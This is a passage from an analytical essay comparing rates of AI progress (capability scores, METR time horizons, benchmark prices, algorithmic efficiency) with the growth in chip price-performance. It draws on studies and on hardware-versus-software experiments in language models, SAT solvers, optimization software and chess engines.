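The ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon doubles, yet they describe much the same progress. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and fitted the formula

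horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes. Applied to three OpenAI models, it gives:

| Model | Capability, C | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

Capability rose by 0.49 units from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by only slightly more, 0.56, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But the horizon grew by 19 minutes in the first step and by 158 in the second. Each fixed increase in capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so when capability rises steadily, the horizon grows exponentially.

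Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. The horizon therefore grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. It doubles every ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or about 4 months. The footnote with the calculation correctly gives 4 months, but the main text of their paper gives "around 5 months". Five months would fit a gain of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their 95% confidence interval.

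Naam cites a similar rule of thumb for the published ECI, that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months and grow sevenfold in a year. At 6 points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, it would double every 10 months.

These conversions summarize past models and may not hold for future ones. The correlation is good (R² = 0.85), but Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most. The conversions do show that whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. The same is true of chips, whose performance per dollar grows exponentially, by 49% a year, or linearly on a logarithmic scale, by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

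A FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic on any chip, so doubling the FLOP per dollar always doubles the arithmetic a dollar buys. But doubling the length of task a model can complete doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. If a 16-hour task mostly needs the same skills as an 8-hour task, applied for longer, the improvement is modest. If the model must also notice on its own that it went wrong hours earlier, the improvement may be much bigger.

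### The price of a fixed score

Measuring progress by price avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers can choose a score on a benchmark, find the cheapest model that reaches it, and check what the same result costs a year later. This measures results per dollar, which can be compared directly with computing power per dollar.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The price therefore halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months, while chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year and takes 1.7 years to double. Cheaper chips explain part of the fall, but they can't be the main reason. Without their contribution, the price would still fall 3.4- to 6.7-fold a year because of better methods, competition between sellers and other factors. The low end of the 5- to 10-fold range is close to the 4.5-fold yearly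 gain that the DeepMind factors for chips and methods imply.

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score offers the best available comparison between AI and chips, but it overstates AI's progress. It tracks only abilities that some model already had, and only as the test measures them. If a developer trains a small model on questions that closely resemble a benchmark, the price of the score will fall sharply, but the price of useful work may not.

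Customers often spend the savings from lower prices on stronger models, or let models work for longer. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth used $23,000 or more. These figures measure spending, not the price of a fixed task, and the researchers were presumably getting more done. But the cost of using the newest best model can rise even while the cost of matching last year's best result falls sharply, so a company that expects its AI bill to fall at least fivefold a year is likely to be disappointed.

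METR has also tried to measure the value of AI work in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI model and a human expert achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model achieves more for the same money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

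An expenditure horizon has a true zero, and it includes the cost of failed ideas and experiments, which a benchmark price leaves out. METR has data from only one contest, and its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, so it doesn't yet have a growth rate to compare with that of chips.

### Which rates belong next to chips

| Measure | Unit | Yearly rate | Is a comparison with chips meaningful? |
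|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | Operations per second per dollar | 1.49-fold growth | This is the chip rate |
| ECI, since September 2024 | Points with an arbitrary zero and size | 14 points | No, because it has no percentage growth or doubling time |
| 50% time horizon, since 2019 | Human working time | 3.6-fold growth | Only loosely: both double, but a doubling of task length has no fixed value |
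| 50% time horizon, since 2024 (January 2026 estimate) | Human working time | 17-fold growth | Only loosely, and the rate depends on the choice of tasks |
| 50% time horizon, November 2026 update | Human working time | About 10-fold growth | Only loosely, for the same reasons |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Dollars per result | 5- to 10-fold fall | Yes, for results that models can already achieve |
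| Expenditure horizon | Dollars | No trend yet | Not yet |

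## How much chips contribute: statistical estimates

Cheaper chips explain only part of the fall in the price of achieving a given result. To estimate how much chips contribute to AI progress as a whole, researchers split the growth of effective compute into better chips, higher spending and better methods. They can measure chips and spending fairly directly, but they have to infer the contribution of methods from past models' results, and their estimates of it differ enormously.

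### The share due to chips

Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for methods, which gives 11.25. Because the factors multiply, the easiest way to compare them is to count doublings. An 11.25-fold increase is about 3.5 doublings, of which chips supply 0.58, spending 1.32 and methods 1.58. Logarithms give the chips' share in one step:

ln 1.5 / ln 11.25 = 0.405 / 2.420 = 17%

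Epoch AI's figures give a similar answer. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year and chip price-performance 1.49-fold. The remaining factor of about 3.4 came from using more chips and running them for longer. If methods improved 3-fold a year, effective compute grew 15-fold, and the share of that growth due to better chips is ln 1.49 / ln 15, or about 15%. If methods improved 6-fold, effective compute grew 30-fold, and the share is ln 1.49 / ln 30, or about 12%.

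| Figures used | Growth in effective compute per year | Chips | Spending and longer training | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 11.25-fold | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Epoch AI, with methods improving 3-fold | 15-fold | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| Epoch AI, with methods improving 6-fold | 30-fold | 12% | 36% | 53% |

(Because of rounding, two of the rows add up to 101%.)

The figures cover different periods, so no row describes an actual year. Epoch AI's trend in training compute starts in 2020, and its trend in price-performance starts in 2023. Genewein and colleagues use six decades of data on chips but only one decade on spending. Some of the estimates for methods go back to 2012.

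The answer also depends slightly on how chip progress is measured. The MIT team's figure of 62% annual growth in the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips isn't adjusted for their rising price. Using that rate instead of 49% raises the chips' share in the last two rows to 18% and 14%.

On Epoch AI's figures, the chips' share could not be much higher than that. It would be largest if methods had not improved at all, and even then it would be ln 1.49 / ln 5, or 25%. Better value from chips therefore accounts for a minority of the growth, however much methods have improved.

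If chips had stopped improving in 2020, AI companies might have spent more to compensate, or they might have given up on models that had become too expensive. Calculating chips' share of past growth doesn't show which would have happened, so it can't be used to predict how much growth there would have been without better chips.

### Training compute and chip sales

Training compute for the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If chip price-performance had grown 49% a year, it would have risen about tenfold in that time. The remaining factor of 1,000 would have come from more chips and longer training.

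Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in the world's supply of AI computing power than of the growth in training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A price-performance gain of 1.49-fold a year is 44% of that 2.5-fold growth on a log scale. Training runs have grown much faster than the supply because a few companies bought a growing share of the chips and used more of them at once.

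Suppose those companies could no longer outgrow the world's supply, and growth in training compute fell from 5-fold a year to 2.5-fold while methods still improved 3-fold. Effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and the chips' share of that growth would rise from 15% to 20% because other sources of growth had slowed.

Plans for data centers suggest that growth at single sites is already slower. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is roughly a doubling each year. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies can't change their plans quickly. However, they can spread a training run over several sites.

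### Inferring the gain from methods

No data sheet lists algorithmic efficiency, so researchers have to infer it by comparing old and new models.

In an early attempt, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published image-recognition programs and found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends heavily on the performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes new methods seem unimportant, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, which makes new methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

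Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided choosing one target by fitting a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known "scaling law":

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable weights it has, and D is the amount of text it was trained on. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. To allow for better methods, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a larger one from 2015. The fitted growth in those factors is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

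In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, the source of the "3-fold" many people quote. Genewein and colleagues also cite two studies of image recognition for their factor of 3, but both found smaller gains. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months equals 1.7-fold a year, and the other study's 9 months equals 2.5-fold.

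If the rate for language models held from 2014 to 2023, better methods helped as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Actual compute grew about a millionfold. If price-performance grew 40% a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did for GPUs used in AI research up to 2021, chips delivered about 20 times more compute per dollar by the end of those nine years. That is about 13% of the combined increase from methods and compute, close to the shares for recent years. But Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain close to 22,000-fold in their data, and they warn that methods that help a huge model may do little for a small one.

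*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate with two others, all with halving times of 6 to 8 months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The other comes from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one estimate is a guess and the other two measure different things, one training a model and the other running it.

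In 2025 Ho and colleagues tried again with capability scores that combine many benchmarks. Their formula was

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. The slope, k, tells how much capability a given increase in compute adds. To find it, they needed models that differ in compute but share the same methods. They had enough data on only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With that slope, the quality of methods behind the best models rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

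The estimates vary widely by model family, from 4-fold for Llama 2 and 5-fold for Llama to 20-fold for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, they range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

A more direct method gives even higher numbers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute that reached each of a series of ability levels had fallen. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other work, the author estimated an overall gain of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

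This measures catching up with the leader. A follower already knows that the result is possible, and it can train a small model on a large model's output without counting the compute that went into the large one. Such reductions in compute are much better evidence of how fast an ability can spread than of how fast better methods improve the best models.

Estimates for the individual levels behind the average ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, and blamed the spread on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The two models were therefore not the main cause, and the commenter withdrew the claim that they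 were. The spread is still a good reason not to trust any one number.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies and gives a best guess of 10-fold, though its author admits that guess might change from day to day.

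| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Models with METR time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | 14% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Best models, by capability score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 12% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10% |
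| MIRI, overall estimate | Catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Not comparable |

The last column assumes that training compute grows 5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. The widest range for how fast methods improve in the best models is 1-fold to 50-fold a year, and the chips' share is 25% at the low end and 7% at the high end. We know very little about how fast methods improve, but the chips' share isn't very sensitive to it.

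### Compute and methods grew together

The main objection to all these estimates is that laboratories used more compute and adopted better methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past models how much each contributed.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated contribution of compute depends on k. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain 0.55 units a year, while training compute grows about 5-fold. If k is 0.20, as for Llama 2, compute supplies 0.20 × ln 5, or 0.32 units, and methods supply the remaining 0.23, which means methods are improving about 3-fold a year. If k is 0.12, as for Llama 3.1, compute supplies only 0.19 units, and methods must be improving about 20-fold a year. Both accounts fit the overall trend equally well, so choosing between them depends on k, which was estimated from four models in each family.

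Laboratories also differ in skill, but a formula that depends only on the date treats them all as equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly bias the 2024 estimate, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, and estimated the separate effects of compute, release date and developer. They estimated that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Even within one company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others, after adjustment for release date.

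Mertens and colleagues' main result, that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, seems to leave a smaller share for methods. If chips supply a quarter of the growth in compute, their share of frontier progress would be 20% to 22%. But the result depends on an odd comparison. In the paper's data, the compute used to train the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold in under two years, between the first period and the last. At 5-fold a year, it should have risen about 14-fold. One reason for the difference is that the early leader in the sample was Llama 2 70B, although the much stronger GPT-4 had come out in March 2023.

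The methods that all developers shared improved 7.5-fold over the same period. If compute had grown only 14-fold, its share of the growth in effective compute would be about 56%, and the chips' share about 14%, which is back in line with the other estimates. Across all 809 models, large and small, compute explains only 32% of the differences in score, so the share it explains depends on which models are compared.

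It is also unclear what the "methods" factor contains. At 10-fold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Some of it may also have come from using a few good methods at a larger scale. Based on later controlled experiments that tested this possibility, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress.

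If so, splitting growth into three independent factors understates how much chips contribute. In the extreme case, where every improvement in methods came from growth in compute, chips would account for 25% of the total, the same as their share of the growth in compute.

### What would happen if compute slowed

Whitfill and colleagues turned this dependence into a forecast. They wanted to know what would happen to METR's time horizon if AI companies could no longer increase their compute so quickly. They derive the answer from four assumptions:

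1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute.
2. Methods improve at the rate dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. The first term allows for ideas getting harder to find. The number of researchers doesn't appear.
3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate.
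4. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at constant exponential rates.

The second assumption implies that the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Methods therefore grow in step with compute, and so does effective compute. For the horizon to have grown at a constant rate as well, each doubling of effective compute must have multiplied it by a constant factor. The result is

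growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute goes from quadrupling each year to doubling, its growth rate on a log scale halves, and the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

If spending stops growing, progress slows much more in the model of Whitfill and colleagues than in a calculation that treats the three factors as independent. With the DeepMind figures, if methods still improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, about 62% of the old pace on a log scale. A time horizon that used to double every 7 months would then double every 11. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress in methods slows too. Compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which is 31% of the old pace on a log scale, and the time horizon doubles only every 23 months. Better chips would then account for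 all the remaining growth, partly because they allow more experiments. The result depends far more on whether methods can keep improving without more compute than on the exact rate at which chips improve.

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In this forecast, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterward. Models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% horizon of one month arrives 7 years later than the simple trend predicts.

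Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would be one year late, and one due at the start of 2034 would be six years late.

### Testing the assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of their model on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, then time horizon plotted against training compute on log scales should form a straight line within each family. The relationship was nearly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for models that had used their compute inefficiently. But the test covered only two families, and the team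 estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks because METR had not measured them directly.

The lines also leveled off slightly for the largest models. If that reflects a real decline in the returns to compute, the estimated delays are too short. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such a decline, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from 2 years to 7.

The assumption of constant growth has held up less well. METR's time horizons have doubled much faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their capability scores, which rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward. Their method also found acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, but METR's results are based on a different measure and show the same trend. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without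 much growth in training compute. Total research compute may have grown faster than training runs did, which would make the acceleration partly consistent with the model. Better data or new training methods could also explain the acceleration, in which case progress depends less on compute than the model assumes.

Faster progress before a slowdown also shortens the delay the slowdown causes. At one doubling every 7 months, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025 would have grown to a 40-hour week around August 2027. In METR's November 2026 update, recent models have already reached that length, although METR has changed its tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, and the four-year delay at 50% reliability would disappear. The 80% horizon is much shorter, so it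 would remain more exposed to the slowdown.

The most consequential assumption is that only compute for experiments limits the discovery of better methods. In this model, even a million AI researchers would not speed up that discovery. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and that their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins, if it ever does. The 7-year delay is therefore not evidence against such an explosion.

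The forecast barely changes if human researchers matter too. In this version of the model, research labor and experimental compute both contribute to new methods, and labor has about twice the weight. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI systems that do research might offset a large slowdown in compute growth. If OpenAI's compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the same formula implies that research labor would have to grow almost 7-fold a year, rather than 1.6-fold, to make up the difference. No company could hire people that fast. But if AI systems could do the work, better models and cheaper inference might increase the effective workforce at something like that rate. This calculation holds only if extra labor can replace missing compute fairly easily.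 If it can't, even a 7-fold increase would not be enough.

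## Old methods against new on the same hardware: controlled experiments

Researchers can use experiments to separate the effects of compute and methods, which they can't do from the record of past models. They train an old type of model and a new one on the same data and measure how much less computation the new one needs for the same result. To test hardware, they run the same program on an old computer and a new one.

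Programmers write new software for new machines, so it may do badly on old ones, and old software may leave much of a new machine idle. Comparing the two on either machine alone is therefore not perfectly fair, so the best experiments test all four combinations of old and new software and hardware.

### Taking a modern language model apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used this approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and since revised. They wanted to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain from better methods that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023.

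They started with a small, modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million weights. They then replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called ablation, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
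| A newer way of encoding word order | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (the rule for a unit's output) | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09-fold |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05-fold |

If the gains from the individual parts multiplied together, the modern model would be about 3.55 times as efficient as one with all the older parts. But when Gundlach and colleagues put in all the older parts at once, to imitate a 2017 Transformer, they measured the modern model as only 1.33 times as efficient.

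They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the individual gains together predicted 21.7 times. These values are somewhat uncertain. Estimates from individual training runs, rather than from curves fitted to many runs, are 5.9-fold for the LSTM comparison and 2.7-fold for the changes since 2017, both still well below the predictions.

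The likely reason is that the parts of a modern model suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Anyone who multiplies the savings claimed in a series of papers will therefore overestimate progress. The claimed savings also tend to be too high, because papers that propose a method generally report a much larger gain than later papers that test it.

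Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested: better training data (about 3-fold), better ways of cutting text into pieces (1.6-fold) and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text (2-fold). This brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

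Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of different sizes. For each type of network, they fitted the curve

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

This small difference in the exponent α has a large effect. To halve the part of the loss above 1.9, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/α), which is about 31,000 for the LSTM and 1,700 for the Transformer. Each halving makes the Transformer's advantage about 18 times as large. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. The imitation 2017 Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the smaller changes since 2017 gave roughly the same gain at every size.

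A second change, in how to divide compute between model size and training text, also matters more at larger scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model. With ten times the compute, the older rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text, while the newer rule makes it 2.8 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much text. The older rule wastes a growing share of compute as the total increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the newer rule using the published formulas and did not train models to measure it.

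They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain since 2012 | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the gain. The paper's abstract still gives a total of 6,930-fold, from an earlier version. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap could come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in the extrapolation.

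If this is right, algorithmic efficiency can rise steadily without a steady supply of new ideas. A laboratory that adopted the Transformer and then invented nothing, but trained a larger model every year, would seem to improve its methods every year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with compute. Its methods would show no improvement over another Transformer. In the projections of Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and 0% when compared with a Transformer.

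Some of the progress that the last section credited to methods would then have been impossible without more compute, and part of that compute came from better chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from the first version of the MIT paper, estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if models had been held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from one invention, the Transformer.

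The scale-dependent share could be even larger. Forethought cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture of experts also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, both well above the constant 2-fold gain that the MIT team assumed.

Compute may also help researchers find such methods. A method that saves little or even does harm in a small test may look like a waste of time but still be valuable at large scale, and researchers would have to run a large test to find out. A laboratory with enough compute would easily notice the Transformer's advantage, since even a clumsy version would beat a large LSTM by a wide margin.

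### From 29 million weights to the frontier

The Transformers in these scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The extrapolation to 2023 therefore covers a factor of about 100,000 in compute. The curves fit the small models with R² of at least 0.98, but a good fit over the measured range doesn't prove that the same line continues so far beyond it.

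Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the difference between the exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger. When they kept the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder test, which also shifts the predicted losses of the small models, gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain held in every case, so it is much more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

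The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while hardly anyone has studied how to scale up an LSTM. Better settings might narrow the gap. The MIT team did try a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse than the one-layer version at every size.

### Small models: methods and chips about level

The MIT team suggests that at around 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold, compared with 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law. Hardware's lead depends on what we count as a method. The 76-fold total, which includes better data, is equivalent to 48% a year from 2012 to 2023, almost the same as the 49% annual growth in chip price-performance.

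A later experiment had a similar result. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on the combinations of seven published model recipes and seven public text collections, from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while replacing the recipe had the same effect as using only 3.7 times as much.

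Here too, the two changes together improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains, about 15-fold over six years rather than 44-fold. That is 1.57-fold a year, barely faster than chips and much slower than the roughly 3-fold yearly gain in the 2024 trend estimate.

Patel and Han think the main benefit of work on model design was to let developers use far more compute without training breaking down, which can't be seen in small models. Data quality may also matter less to larger models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. The split they found between data and design could therefore be quite different for frontier models.

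For a small laboratory with fixed compute per model, methods and chips seem to have improved at similar rates. Frontier laboratories gained much more from methods because they were also increasing their compute, so presenting their rate of progress as everyone's would be misleading.

### Logic solvers on old and new computers

Researchers in other fields ran comparisons like these long before language models were important. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) has the clearest design. A SAT solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy every logical condition in a given set, or prove that none exist.

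The team took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran them on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The average number solved was:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new computer alone added 27 solved problems, and the new software alone added 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the extra 70 between hardware and software. If we average each one's contribution over the two possible orders of upgrading, hardware gets 45% of the total gain and software 55%. Counting every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve gives an even split.

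Some solvers gained far more from better hardware than others. Twenty years of hardware progress raised the score of siege, a 2003 solver, from 37 to 93, but that of Grasp, a 1996 solver, only from 73 to 76. MapleSat won a 2019 competition, yet on the old computer it solved fewer problems than either of the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it for modern machines. If so, testing on the old computer made newer methods look worse than they were.

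### Optimization software

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest set of shipments that fills every order. Mixed-integer problems add quantities that must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which makes them much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period.

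Hardware made both linear and mixed-integer problems about 20 times faster to solve, according to Koch and colleagues. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 9 for linear problems and 50 for mixed-integer ones, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000. On a log scale, hardware accounts for 58% of the speedup for linear problems and 43% for mixed-integer ones. Speedups vary widely between problems, and the averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms because new solvers finish many problems in seconds that old ones can't finish in any reasonable time.

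Other estimates for mixed-integer solvers are far higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes 1,892 problems on which the software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held fixed. By comparison, a 50-fold gain over two decades is a doubling only every three and a half years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015, and a gain of about 570,000-fold from hardware between 1993 and 2015. The earlier starting date and the choice of problems probably each explain some of the difference.

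The 570,000-fold figure for hardware probably overstates the improvement in chips. It implies growth of 83% a year, about twice the rate of Moore's law, so it probably reflects larger machines with more processors.

It is getting harder to attribute gains to hardware or software alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that solvers now make better use of GPUs. When a program solves linear problems faster because someone redesigned its algorithm for a GPU, both the hardware and the software contribute to the speedup.

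### Chess engines

Chess engines are convenient for this kind of test because anyone can run an old one against a new one. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the program Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good desktop processor at a similar price rose 8-fold. Multiplying the two gains gives a roughly 256-fold improvement, or eight doublings, of which hardware supplied three (38%).

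The author estimates that computation explains 30% to 50% of the improvement in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. The range is wide because the gap between versions is 631 points in Stockfish's own tests but 379 on an independent rating list. All the games were fast, and longer games might give a different result.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An earlier test, *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. The author simulated the slower machine by limiting how many positions the program could examine.

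Scale also mattered in chess, where the newer software's advantage shrank on very slow machines. At its largest, the advantage was equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, did even worse on slow hardware, needing about twice the computation of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000.

### The shares side by side

Katja Grace collected similar evidence much earlier, from past data rather than new experiments, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (MIRI, 2013). The review covers SAT solvers, mixed-integer programming, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, integer factoring and parts of machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that the algorithmic gains mostly came in small steps.

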